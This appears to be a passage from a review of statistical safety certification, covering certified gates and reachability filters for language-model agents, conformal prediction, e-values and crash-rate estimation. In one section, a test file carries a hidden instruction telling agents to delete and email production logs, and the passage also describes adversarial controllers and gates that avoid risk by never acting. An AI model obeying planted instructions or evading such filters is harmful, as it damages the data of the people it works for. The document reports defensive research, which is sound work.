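Many decisions, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent, have no such rule. For these, Delattre and colleagues train a neural network on labelled examples to act as the gate. CAGE-Lip uses a Lipschitz bound to certify that the gate's answer remains "allow" under every listed error. CAGE-RS adds random noise to the record thousands of times and uses the share of "allow" answers to reach a similar conclusion with a stated confidence level. Like a classifier's certified radius, both certificates show that the gate's answer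 is stable, but the gate may still disagree with the policy.

One experiment used a policy that the researchers wrote and records based on real payment data. They picked out 6,032 records that were safe as received but unsafe under some combination of the listed errors. A gate that guarantees safety under these errors should approve none of those records.

| Gate | Share of the 6,032 records approved |
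|---|---|
| The policy, applied to the record as received | 100% |
| A large language model as judge | 92% |
| A language model told which errors were possible | 44% (± 43 points) |
| CAGE-Lip | 1.5% |
| CAGE-RS | 0% |
| CAGE-Exact | 0% |

The 100% in the first row is true by definition, because the researchers chose records that the policy permits as received. In this experiment, 8.2% of the actions that CAGE-Lip certified were unsafe under at least one listed error. The certificates were still valid for the network, but the network had learned the policy imperfectly.

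In another test, the policy was simply that a transaction must not be fraudulent. A certified gate cleared 37% of transactions without human review. When an attacker could alter records within the allowance, the certified gate let through 4.4% of the frauds, compared with 53.2% for an uncertified gate that cleared the same number of transactions. Each fraud that the certified gate let through still had a valid certificate.

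The certificates also reduce automation considerably. On ordinary payment traffic, CAGE-Exact cleared 57% of decisions and sent the other 43% to a person. The learned versions, tested on other data, cleared between 2% and 14%.

Nobody knows how often the problem arises in practice. In the settings with ordinary traffic, about 3% to 12% of records fell into the gap between separate and joint checks, but the researchers had written many of the policies themselves. They did find the pattern in French social housing rules, where the income limit depends on the zone. A gate that checked only the record as received approved all 1,773 test cases in the gap, while CAGE-Exact approved none. The researchers searched for deployed AI agents with limits that depend on a record's source but found no documented example.

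### When the confidence runs out

Each CAGE-RS certificate relies on a fresh random sample, and there is up to a 1 in 1,000 chance that an unlucky sample will produce a certificate that is false of the gate. After 1,000 decisions, the union bound on the chance of at least one such false certificate reaches 100%, so it no longer gives any useful guarantee about the whole run.

Delattre and colleagues tried dividing a total of 1% among all the decisions. In a finance test, CAGE-RS with no correction could certify 12% of the records that were safe under every listed error. That share fell to 3.5% for a run of 1,000 decisions and to 0.5% for a run of a million. CAGE-Lip takes no samples, so its share in the same test stayed at 64% however long the run was.

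CAGE-Lip still depends on its other assumptions. The researchers set the allowance of 0.10 to cover about 95% of the drift they measured after injecting faults, and some records drift further. On the payment data, records more than about 10 seconds old exceeded the allowance more than 5% of the time. As the records' age grew from one minute to 120 days, the share of unsafe approvals in the whole system rose from 1.8% to 7.1%. All the unsafe approvals came from records outside the allowance.

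CAGE also certifies one decision at a time. An agent with a limit of €1,000 per transfer could make ten transfers of €900, each with a valid certificate and a margin of €100, and send €9,000 in total. If the total matters, the policy has to include a running total, just as the vehicle's constraint has to include its speed as well as the gap.

### A certificate for the whole task

Another approach is to calculate the risk of the whole run instead of certifying each action separately. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) do this for agents built on language models. They place a filter between the agent and its tools, and bound the probability that the agent causes irreversible harm before its task ends.

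The method first replaces the agent's whole history with a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates. In the test system, which imitates a company's files, the predicates record whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it has permission to write, whether someone has confirmed the change, and whether it has issued a destructive command. Each combination of answers is a state. The agent's actions are types of tool call, and one of them, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person.

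Next, they use logs of past runs to estimate how often each action in each state leads to each next state. Estimates from logs are uncertain, so they surround each set of estimated probabilities with a confidence set, which contains all the probabilities that the data don't rule out. If n is the number of observations, k the number of possible next states, R the number of state-action pairs and 1 − δ the confidence level, the set has the radius

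radius = √( (2 / n) × ln( (2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ ) )

The radius limits the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. With n = 4,000, k = 2, R = 96 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.064. Each of the two probabilities can then differ from its estimate by up to half the radius, or 0.032, so a command that misfired in 12% of the logged cases could have a true misfire rate as high as 15.2%.

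An agent's earlier results influence which actions it tries next, so the number of observations depends on what they show. To keep the formula valid, Baheri and Wei decide before seeing the logs how many observations of each pair to use, then take exactly that many and discard the rest. If a pair has too few, they assume nothing about its probabilities and use the worst of the action's listed possible outcomes in the calculation.

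The third step is worst-case value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the task. Let V₀ be 1 in unsafe states and 0 in all others. With k steps left, the worst-case probability of harm from state s is

Vₖ(s) = the largest value of Σ q(s′) × Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The maximum is over every action that the filter permits in s and every set of probabilities q in that action's confidence set. V stays at 1 in unsafe states, because the harm can't be undone, and at 0 after HALT.

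For example, suppose an agent can only repeat one action, and the data are consistent with up to a 0.5% chance of harm each time. Then V₁ is 0.5%, V₂ is 0.5% + 99.5% × 0.5%, or just under 1%, and V₁₀ is 4.9%. The calculation adds up the risk over the run, as the union bound does, but counts only the risk of states and actions the agent could reach.

Finally, a program chooses the filter by permitting every action, then removing one at a time until the bound for the starting state is within the risk budget. Since the calculation assumes the worst permitted action at every step, the bound covers any controller behind the filter, whether it is a language model, a script or an attacker. A company can replace the model without repeating the calculation, as long as the tools, permissions, predicates and definition of harm stay the same.

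### Results on a grid and in a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid, where they knew the true probabilities. The agent had 16 steps to cross between opposite corners without entering a block of nine unsafe cells in the middle. Without a filter, the worst controller almost always reached an unsafe cell. A filter built from 12,000 logged runs had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. They then rebuilt the filter from 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk was below the certified risk every time.

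Because of this caution, the filter forbade about half of the available state-action pairs. It would have forbidden about a quarter if the method could have used all the logged observations.

The file-system task was to make an authorised change after getting confirmation. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A filter that took the observed frequencies as exact gave unseen outcomes a probability of zero, so it forbade nothing and certified zero risk. An adversarial controller subject to this filter caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter treated actions with no data as potentially harmful. It forbade 4.2% of the pairs, and the controller caused no harm.

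Three small language models from the Qwen2.5 family, each at two settings, also ran behind the filter, as did the scripted agent. Each of these seven controllers ran 150 times. In 39 of these runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the share of unsafe runs ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the controller. With it, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe. That count alone shows with 95% confidence only that the average unsafe rate was below about 0.29%. The stronger claim, about every possible controller, depends on the proof and its assumptions.

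The bound covers one task, so the risk accumulates over many. If the risk were 7.2% per task, the level certified on the grid, ten independent tasks would have a 53% chance of at least one unsafe outcome. The 95% confidence level doesn't weaken with each task, because every task shares one set of logs, whereas CAGE-RS draws a new sample for each decision.

### The cost of a wrong abstraction

The proof assumes that the predicates and the chosen action contain everything in the history that affects what happens next. Suppose the agent deletes files from a folder that used to be temporary but that colleagues now share. If no predicate records the change, the calculation can't distinguish a harmless deletion from a destructive one.

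Baheri and Wei calculate what a limited error of this kind costs. Let η be the largest amount by which the probabilities of the next state can differ between two histories with the same predicates, adding up the differences over all outcomes. For a task of T steps, the bound rises by at most

T × η / 2

With ten steps and η = 0.01, this is 5 percentage points, equal to the entire risk budget in the file-system experiment.

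They also tested for such errors by checking whether the previous state helped predict the next one. When they removed the predicate for confirmation, the test found a dependence in 4 of the 7 pairs with enough data and estimated η at 0.18, which would add up to 90 percentage points over ten steps. With all the predicates in place, the test found no dependence in any of 15 pairs and estimated η at 0.08, but random variation alone could have produced estimates of up to about 0.20. The data were therefore far too noisy to confirm a value as small as 0.01. As Baheri and Wei acknowledge, the test can show that a set of predicates is wrong but not that it is right.

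The formula covers only the outcomes that the engineers have listed, so the guarantee no longer holds if they leave out a state that an action could lead to. This is more of a concern with stronger models because they may be better at finding unlisted effects of permitted actions, even though they can't choose a forbidden action any more easily than a weak model can.

### Situations nobody proposed

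*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) gives this kind of omission its own term in the bound. The paper covers agents that act on stored memories, which may be out of date or planted by an attacker. In its example, an agent remembers that a folder is disposable and that an email address is approved, and it proposes to delete the folder's contents and send a note to the address.

A program lists situations that might fit the evidence. In one, both memories are correct. In another, the folder now holds shared results, so deleting its contents would be harmful. In a third, the address is no longer valid, so sending the note would be harmful. The program scores how badly each situation fits the evidence and discards those that score above a threshold. The designers set the threshold using past cases in which they know the truth, so that the program keeps the true situation with probability at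 least 1 − α. The program permits an action only if that action is safe in every remaining situation.

An unsafe action can then get through in two ways, assuming that the program judges correctly which actions are safe in each situation. The program may discard the true situation, which has a probability of at most α if the situation was on the list. Or the true situation may never have been on the list, which has probability β. Together these give

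chance of an unsafe action ≤ β + (1 − β) × α ≤ α + β

More past cases help designers set the threshold but do not affect β. In a simulation with α at 5%, 2.6% of runs ended in an unsafe action when the list always included the true situation. When the researchers left the true situation out about 10% of the time, the share of unsafe runs rose to 10.1%, below the bound of 15.1%. The program never fell back on refusing in these runs. With the true situation missing, the remaining situations could all lead to the same wrong action.

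The bound applies to one decision, and Akewar and Ranjan warn that it doesn't give a tight guarantee for a long mission. One option they suggest is dividing a total risk budget among the decisions. Dividing 5% equally among 20 decisions would set α at 0.25% for each. Their method would then need at least 399 past cases with known answers, compared with 19 for a single decision at 5%. β would still add up over the 20 decisions, and only better lists would reduce it.

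Each run of the simulation had three to six possible situations, with exact rules for which actions were safe. The researchers present the simulation as a check that the mechanism works, and it does not indicate how large β would be for a real agent.

### Harm from not acting

A filter that can only refuse actions can prevent only the harm those actions would cause. It can't ensure that the system takes an action needed for safety. Blocking the unconscious F-16 pilot's commands would not have saved him, because the aircraft had to pull up. Similarly, a vehicle that stops on a railway crossing has to move, and an agent that discovers a leaked password has to revoke it.

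Baheri and Wei assume that the agent can always halt and that halting is always safe. This is reasonable for an agent about to edit a file, but less so for one that has deleted customer records from an old database and not yet copied them all to the new one. If halting can cause harm, the designers need a recovery action that they have separately shown to be safe, as in runtime assurance.

Refusal can't make a system useful either. Baheri and Wei point out that a filter that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero, so it meets every risk budget. At one setting, their smallest language model always began with a command that the filter forbade, and all 150 runs ended in a safe halt with the task not done. But for the middle-sized model, the filter raised the success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because blocking a premature command led the model to go back and get confirmation.

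A safety result therefore means little without the refusal rate. In Akewar and Ranjan's simulation, a version that could only act or refuse took an unsafe action in 2.5% of runs and refused in 52.8%. When the program could first make one harmless enquiry, such as checking who owned the folder, refusals fell to 2.4% and unsafe actions stayed almost the same, at 2.6%. Gathering evidence restored most of the usefulness lost to refusals without loosening the rule for acting.

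Attackers can also exploit refusal. Delattre and colleagues simulated an attacker who chose transactions close to the policy's limits, and the share of transactions that CAGE referred to a person rose from 41% to 99%. CAGE approved nothing unsafe, but its operators would have had to review almost every transaction by hand.

### Certifying a minimum rate of action

Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, proposes adding a minimum rate of action to the certificate. The setting is a security centre where a language model labels each alert with a type of attack or leaves it to an analyst. Suppose the centre requires that the model mislabel at most 5% of all alerts. This risk is a product:

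risk = share of alerts labelled × error rate among the labelled alerts

A model that labels nothing meets the requirement. So does a model that labels 4% of the alerts and gets every one wrong.

Li's certificate requires the risk to be at most α and the share of labelled alerts to be at least ρ. The model therefore correctly labels at least ρ − α of all alerts, and the error rate among those it labels is at most α / ρ. With α = 5% and ρ = 80%, it correctly labels at least 75% of all alerts and mislabels at most 6.25% of those it labels.

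To certify the minimum rate, the centre runs the model on a fresh sample of m alerts with all its settings fixed. With confidence 1 − δ, the true rate is at least

observed rate − √( ln(1 / δ) / (2m) )

At 90% confidence, the deduction is 3 percentage points for 1,288 alerts, but 21 points for 26 alerts.

Li applied this to 18 combinations of six language models and three sets of alerts, with a risk limit of 5% and a minimum rate of 50%. Sixteen passed. The two that failed had certified rates of 35% and 8.4%, and no other threshold would have raised either to 50% within the risk limit. Two of the 16 that passed exceeded the risk limit in at least one of five random splits of the data. The risk guarantee permits this because it holds on average over splits, not for each one. For the same reason, Li doesn't combine the risk limit and the minimum rate into a single confidence level.

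The work began with a classifier that met its risk limit by never labelling an alert. Li later retrained it 20 times, and none of the retrained versions did this, so the paper withdraws the claim that the classifier was inherently unable to act. The mathematical point still holds, but it is not known how often real systems degenerate in this way.

A minimum rate is also an average over all alerts, so it can't ensure that the model acts on any particular one. A model could meet a minimum of 80% by labelling the routine alerts and leaving every serious intrusion in the queue for an analyst.

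## How can observed margins be turned into probabilities?

The calculations for a whole run start from a violation probability per decision, such as 1 in 10,000. A margin alone doesn't give that probability, because 3 m may be many times the usual prediction error or barely twice it. But a vehicle that logs its margins can also log its prediction errors, and engineers can estimate a probability from that record.

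The result usually involves two percentages, as in "with 95% confidence, at most 10% of stops overrun the allowance". The 10% is an upper bound on the vehicle's violation probability. The 95% is the confidence level of the method, which means that if many engineers repeated the tests and the calculation, at least 95% of them would report a true bound. More tests can raise the confidence level, but they don't change how often the vehicle overruns.

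### An allowance from past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a list of past errors into an error allowance. Suppose engineers make 19 brake tests at the depot and record how far each real stopping distance exceeded the calculated one. They take the 18th smallest error, say 1.2 m, as the allowance. The chance that the next stop exceeds its calculated distance by more than 1.2 m is at most 10%. The vehicle's 3 m margin covers the allowance with 1.8 m left.

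To see why, we can add the next error to the list, making 20. If nothing sets the next stop apart from the tests, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. It exceeds the allowance only if it comes 19th or 20th, which has a 2 in 20 chance. The calculation doesn't depend on the errors following a normal curve or any other particular distribution.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the general rule. For n tests and a violation probability α, the allowance is the kth smallest error, where

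k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

If k is larger than n, the method gives no finite allowance. Bounding the violation probability at 1 in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 tests.

The 10% in the example is an average over both the 19 tests and the next stop. Engineers who happen to get an unusually good set of tests will choose too small an allowance. If the stops are independent, there is about an 8% chance that the chosen allowance has a true violation probability above 20%.

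A stricter version of the rule separates the two percentages. To claim a violation probability of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, the engineers use

k = n × (1 − α + √( ln(1 / δ) / (2n) )), rounded up

With 1,000 tests, α = 10% and 95% confidence, the allowance is the 939th smallest error, whereas the simpler rule gives the 901st. With fewer than 150 tests, this version gives no finite allowance.

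Errors within one run are rarely independent. For example, a worn brake pad affects every stop. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) therefore treats a whole run as one sample. For the depot vehicle, the engineers would record only the largest error in each delivery run. The resulting allowance covers every recorded moment of the next run with probability 1 − α, regardless of how the errors within a run depend on each other. However, a day of driving then yields only a few dozen samples instead of hundreds of thousands.

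### When the allowance changes the errors

The condition that nothing sets the next stop apart is called exchangeability. It means that the errors, including the next one, would have the same joint distribution in any order. Errors from tests on dry asphalt are not exchangeable with the error from a stop in the rain. Errors under one controller are not exchangeable with errors under another either, which is a problem because the purpose of the allowance is to change how the vehicle drives.

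*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs a system in which this turns safe behaviour into certain failure. A state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below zero. In the model, x changes at the rate u, where u is the command. The true rate is −(1 + x) × u, so x moves in the opposite direction.

During the tests the command is always −0.3, which pushes the real x up, so every run is safe. The largest model error over 2 s is below about 1.34 in 90% of runs, and the engineers use that figure as the allowance in a safety filter. The model predicts that a command of −0.3 would push x down, so the filter replaces it with a positive command of at least 0.84 (for a barrier that may shrink at half its value per second). This drives the real x below zero within 1.2 s from every starting point. The model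 error in these runs is at least 2.5, so it exceeds the allowance in every run.

The 2025 paper has a less extreme case than a model that gets the direction wrong. In a simulation, a car passes a pedestrian who moves away from it, but the car's predictor assumes that the pedestrian walks straight on. Engineers want a radius around the predicted path that contains the real path in 90% of runs. They compute it from 1,000 runs. The car then replans with the new radius, and the pedestrian reacts to the new plan.

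When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simply recomputed the radius after each round, the share of paths inside it fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had settled. The share also fell sharply when they computed the radius once and kept it fixed.

Their remedy adds an allowance for the change of plan itself. Let q be the quantile from the latest round, and let κ be the most that the errors can grow for each metre of change in the allowance. The new allowance must satisfy

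new allowance ≥ q + κ × |new allowance − old allowance|

If the old allowance is 3 m, q is 1.5 m and κ is 0.5, the smallest solution is 2 m. The car approaches the smaller allowance in steps and collects new data at each step. In the pedestrian simulation, the radius shrank to about 0.78 and the share of paths inside it stayed at the 90% target. The two simpler methods that never updated their data had produced a radius of about 0.54, which was too small.

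κ is hard to find. Its theoretical value grows exponentially with the length of the run, so it can be useless for long runs, and the proof that the allowance settles down requires κ to be below one third. Engineers also have to start from an allowance they already know is safe. In a second simulation, with quadcopters, every method, including those with no correction, avoided all collisions. The researchers attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had been trained to avoid collisions and reacted little to changes in the allowance. The correction matters most where other people or machines respond strongly to such changes.

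Engineers can also reweight the old data to resemble the new conditions, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that this requires comparing the two distributions, which is hard in practice, especially with many variables. Some papers state the assumption without removing the risk. For example, *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges that its switching controller may encounter different states from those in its calibration data.

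### Betting against an allowance

In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) avoid the batch of tests by having the controller test allowances while it drives. It starts with a large allowance that the designers know to be sufficient, then tests smaller ones.

The data are barrier losses. At each check, the software predicts the next value of the control barrier function h, and a tenth of a second later it measures the real value. The barrier loss is the shortfall:

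loss = predicted h − real h, or zero if the real h is higher

When the depot vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² from 10 m/s, the predicted h is 2.76 m. If the real value is 2.72 m, the loss is 0.04 m. The filter subtracts an allowance c from the prediction before it applies the usual rule, which in this example requires h to keep at least nine tenths of its value. If the loss is at most c, the real h also satisfies the rule. With h at 3 m and c at 0.05 m, the prediction must be at least 2.75 m, so braking at 3 m/s² passes. With c at 0.2 m, the prediction must be at least 2.9 m, and the vehicle has to brake at about 3.6 m/s².

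The designers list some candidate allowances, for example 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 m. For each, the software tests the pessimistic hypothesis that the loss exceeds the candidate with a probability of at least 10% at every check. It does this by a kind of betting. A gambler who doubts the hypothesis starts with €1. Each time the loss stays within the candidate, the stake grows by 5%. Each time it doesn't, the stake shrinks to 55%. If the hypothesis is true with a probability of exactly 10%, the average factor is

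0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

so the bet is fair, and if the probability is higher, the gambler loses on average. The size of the stake is called an e-value, and a large one is evidence against the hypothesis.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, applies to a fair or losing game in which the gambler's stake starts at 1 and never goes below zero. The chance that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, a true hypothesis therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever producing an e-value of 20. After 62 checks in a row without an exceedance, the stake is 1.05⁶² = 20.6, and the software certifies the candidate. If there is one exceedance along the way, certification takes 74 good checks instead of 62.

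The word "ever" matters because an ordinary statistical test assumes that the engineer fixes the number of observations beforehand and looks once. An engineer who looks after every observation, and stops as soon as the result is favourable, will eventually get a favourable result by chance. Ville's inequality covers all the looks together, so the software can check the stake ten times a second. The observations don't have to be independent or exchangeable. The factor only has to average at most 1 given everything that has happened so far, including the controller's own reactions.

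The 5% and 55% depend on the size of the bet. The largest bet the method allows multiplies the stake by about 1.11 after each good check and would certify after 29 of them, but a single exceedance would permanently reduce the stake to zero. Trakas and colleagues run several bets of different sizes in parallel and average the stakes.

They also show that the 5% covers all the candidates together. A larger allowance is never exceeded more often than a smaller one, so its stake is always at least as high. The proof uses this order instead of adding up a separate 5% for each candidate.

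### A certificate about the past

At ten checks a second, 62 good checks take 6.2 seconds. The theorem then gives 95% confidence that the chance of exceeding the allowance was below 10% at some check before the certificate was issued, without identifying which check. It doesn't justify concluding from six seconds on one stretch of asphalt that the allowance will be enough for the rest of the year.

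Trakas and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated share prices, where the "loss" is the day's fall in price and the certificate must rule out a violation probability of 5%. An allowance of 2.3% received its certificate on day 725. Its true risk was below 5% that day but later rose above that level again.

Designers leave a buffer so that they can use a certificate for the next action. If they can tolerate a violation probability of 15% per check, they might test at 10% and keep 5 percentage points for any increase since the test. They then need a limit on how fast the risk can grow as the state, command and disturbances change. If it can rise by at most 2 points for each 1 m/s of change in speed, and nothing else changes, a certificate earned at a steady 6 m/s is valid between 3.5 and 8.5 m/s. Outside that range, the vehicle returns to the large allowance until a newer test succeeds.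 New tests start at regular intervals, and the method divides the 5% error probability among them so that the confidence level covers the whole drive.

The limits on growth are an assumption. The betting doesn't use them and can't check them, so the designers have to derive them from the physics or estimate them from other data. If the depot switches to tyres that behave differently and the limits don't allow for the change, the certificate no longer supports the action.

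The experiments simulated a wheeled robot in a maze, with 200 runs for each method and setting. Random pushes of changing strength displaced the robot. The tolerated probability of a violation was 30% per step. A violation means that h fell faster than the filter's rule permits, which is less serious than hitting a wall. In the setting below, the researchers tested at 25% with a confidence level of 80%.

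| Method | Average allowance, relative to the fallback | Average time to finish | Steps with a violation | Runs in which the risk went above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback allowance throughout | 100% | 54.4 s | 0% | 0% |
| Certified, crudest limits on growth | 97% | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0% |
| Certified, tightest limits on growth | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |

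Quantile tracking, a relative of conformal prediction, continually adjusts the allowance so that the long-run average frequency of exceedances matches its target. With it, the vehicle drove almost exactly as it did with the best certified version, but the risk at individual moments often exceeded the limit. So the certificates worked as the theorem guarantees, but they saved only 3 seconds out of 54, and none with crude limits on growth.

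The guarantee is weak over a whole run. For n steps after the first certificate could appear, Trakas and colleagues bound the chance that the robot leaves the permitted set by

δ + 1 − (1 − tolerated probability)ⁿ

With δ at 20% and a tolerated probability of 30%, this bound reaches 100% at the fifth step. A tolerated probability of 1 in 10,000 would keep the bound useful over hundreds of steps, but the test would need far more data. Even with the boldest bet, certifying a violation probability of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 checks with no exceedances.

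### From near misses to collisions

Conformal prediction and betting both rely on counting events that have happened. A depot with no collisions has none to count, though it may have many near misses. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates how likely values beyond the observed range are. It can estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood, and traffic researchers apply it to collisions.

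*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses the most common form. The researchers take the time to collision in each conflict and reverse its sign, so that larger values are more dangerous and a crash lies at zero. They then fit a curve to the values above a threshold. A theorem says that for a wide range of distributions, the excess over a high enough threshold approximately follows one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions. For an excess y,

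chance that a near miss exceeds y = (1 + ξ × y / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. The curve ends at a finite value if ξ is negative, is exponential if ξ is zero, and has a long tail if ξ is positive.

Suppose the depot vehicle has 10,000 encounters with people and forklifts, and in 100 of them the time to collision drops below 1.5 s. A collision, where that time reaches zero, is an excess of 1.5 s. If σ is 0.3 s, the estimate depends on ξ as follows.

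| ξ | Near misses below 0.9 s, out of 100 | Estimated chance of a collision per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 8 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 11 | 1 in 102,000 |
| 0 | 14 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 1 in 5,800 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data can hardly distinguish one row from the next. The four curves nearly agree over the observed margins but differ enormously at a margin of zero. Engineers can put a confidence interval around the estimate, but it accounts only for sampling error and is valid only if the curve keeps the same form all the way to a collision.

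Extreme value methods are attractive because they don't require waiting for crashes. According to the 2026 simulation study, earlier work found that they predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models, which need crash records.

*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies the theory to automated driving, using sensor data from cars run by Waymo, a driverless-taxi company. For each pair of vehicles in conflict, it takes the lowest time to collision, calculated in two dimensions to cover merging and lane changes as well. It fits the extreme value model to these minimums, then uses the model to estimate risk over short periods, such as the next 3 s. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, describes similar work across six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and a later extension that adds near misses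 between vehicles and roadside structures.

The 2024 study compares the number of near misses its model predicts with the number observed at six sites, for several thresholds. This is a fair test of the curve in the range where there are data, but a much weaker test of the crash risk, which lies outside that range.

A more basic objection is that collisions may not be extreme near misses. A driver who brakes slightly late has a near miss, and one who brakes even later has a crash, so the two lie on one scale. But a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may have had no near misses of that kind before the collision. No record of times to collision, however long, would have contained milder versions of the dragging of the pedestrian in San Francisco. The Challenger O-rings could also fail in a way that the erosion data didn't measure.

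Despite this objection, the method is still useful, but only for estimating collisions that develop through falling times to collision. Engineers have to estimate other collisions separately. They can't simply assume that these are few for automated vehicles, whose mistakes are often unlike a human driver's.

### Steering a simulator towards failure

In a simulator, engineers can produce collisions instead of extrapolating to them, but rare ones take a very long time to appear. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the relative error of an estimate from N plain runs as about 1 / √(N × p), where p is the failure probability. Estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 1% therefore takes 10 billion runs.

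Importance splitting uses the margin to reduce the number of simulation runs needed. It breaks a rare failure into a chain of less rare steps, each conditional on the one before. If one run in ten gets within 5 m of the obstacle, one in ten of those gets within 3 m, and so on, six such steps give a probability of one in a million. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that, for a failure of probability p, the number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/p in subset simulation, a closely related method, and with 1/p itself in plain simulation.

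Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, use the robustness of a temporal-logic formula as the margin. Their program works like this:

1. Run 250 simulations and sort them by robustness.
2. Discard the 25 safest, and set the threshold at the boundary.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a surviving one, up to the moment when its robustness first fell below the threshold, and simulate the rest again with new random errors.
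4. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, where the formula fails.

Each round keeps nine tenths of the runs, so after m rounds the estimate is 0.9ᵐ times the share of the final runs that fail. Estimating a probability of 1 in 20,000 takes about 94 rounds and 2,600 runs, most of them only partial. The same number of plain runs would probably contain no failure.

The test was a simulated 4-second motorway lane change in which the only randomness was error in the car's perception. Innes and Ramamoorthy estimated how often the car would break each of four traffic rules and compared their estimates with the results of 100,000 plain simulation runs.

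| Rule | 100,000 plain runs | Splitting | 250 plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 0.88% | 1.2% |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0% |
| Don't obstruct traffic | 0.36% | 0.47% | 0% |
| Don't pass traffic on the left | 0.0048% | 0.035% | 0% |

Splitting did well on the first three rules but overestimated the probability of the rarest violation about sevenfold. The reference figure for that rule is uncertain because it rests on about five failures. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the method has no guaranteed limit on its error for a fixed number of runs. It therefore estimates a violation probability without giving a confidence level.

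The estimate also depends on how well the margin indicates closeness to failure. If too many runs end up with the same robustness, the program can't rank them and has to stop, which happened often when it discarded too few or too many runs at a time. If there are several ways to fail, the samples can get trapped near one of them. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) proposes keeping samples in several directions at every level to prevent this. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) concludes that heuristic or learned methods that search with substitute measures of danger aren't accurate enough to reproduce failures. Engineers in industry already use subset simulation on driving systems, according to *From Research to Practice* (2026), and name the number of variables in a traffic scenario as the main obstacle.

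Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) estimated the probability of a crash in a simulator, where a car follows another at 70 km/h and has to brake when the car ahead stops. Ten thousand ordinary runs produced no crashes. They then used importance sampling, which makes perception errors artificially common and weights the results to correct for this. Their adaptive version, which learned from the runs with the smallest margins, produced 52 crashes in 100 runs and an estimated probability of about 5 in 10¹⁵. A cruder version produced 77 crashes in 100 runs but an estimate of about 3 in 10⁴⁸, because nearly all its crashes came from sequences of errors that would practically never occur.

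Even the better estimate amounts to one crash in 200 trillion runs. The simulation left out false detections and any effect of weather or time of day on perception errors. The chance that one of these omissions matters on a real road is far greater than 1 in 200 trillion.

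## How much evidence does an accident rate need, and can a certificate reduce it?

The most direct way to estimate an accident rate is to run the real system and count its accidents. A good system may have none, and its developer then has to work out how low a rate that record supports.

### The rule of three

Suppose the depot vehicle has to stop for an obstacle n times and never hits one. If every stop has the same probability p of a collision and the stops are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

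(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 stops without a collision, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the probability of a collision is at most 1 in 1,000 per stop. If it were higher, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no collisions. With one collision in n stops, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, so the same claim requires about 4,700 stops.

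The same rule gives a bound of about 0.29% for the 1,050 safe runs of AI agents with Baheri and Wei's filter. Each of the seven controllers ran only 150 times, so the bound for any one of them is 2%.

### Road deaths and failures per billion hours

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a developer's vehicle must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's report for the research organisation RAND, made this argument well known.

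Showing that a vehicle is safer than human drivers can take far longer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) quotes RAND's figure of about 5 billion miles for a vehicle that is 20% safer. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the safer vehicle about 43. A count that averages 43 has a standard deviation of √43 ≈ 6.6, and 95% confidence requires a difference of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 11 deaths, which is the gap between 54 and 43.

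Kalra and Paddock estimate that supporting a claim about a vehicle's accident rate takes hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of test miles, depending on the claim. Test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so test-driving alone could not show before release that a vehicle was safe enough.

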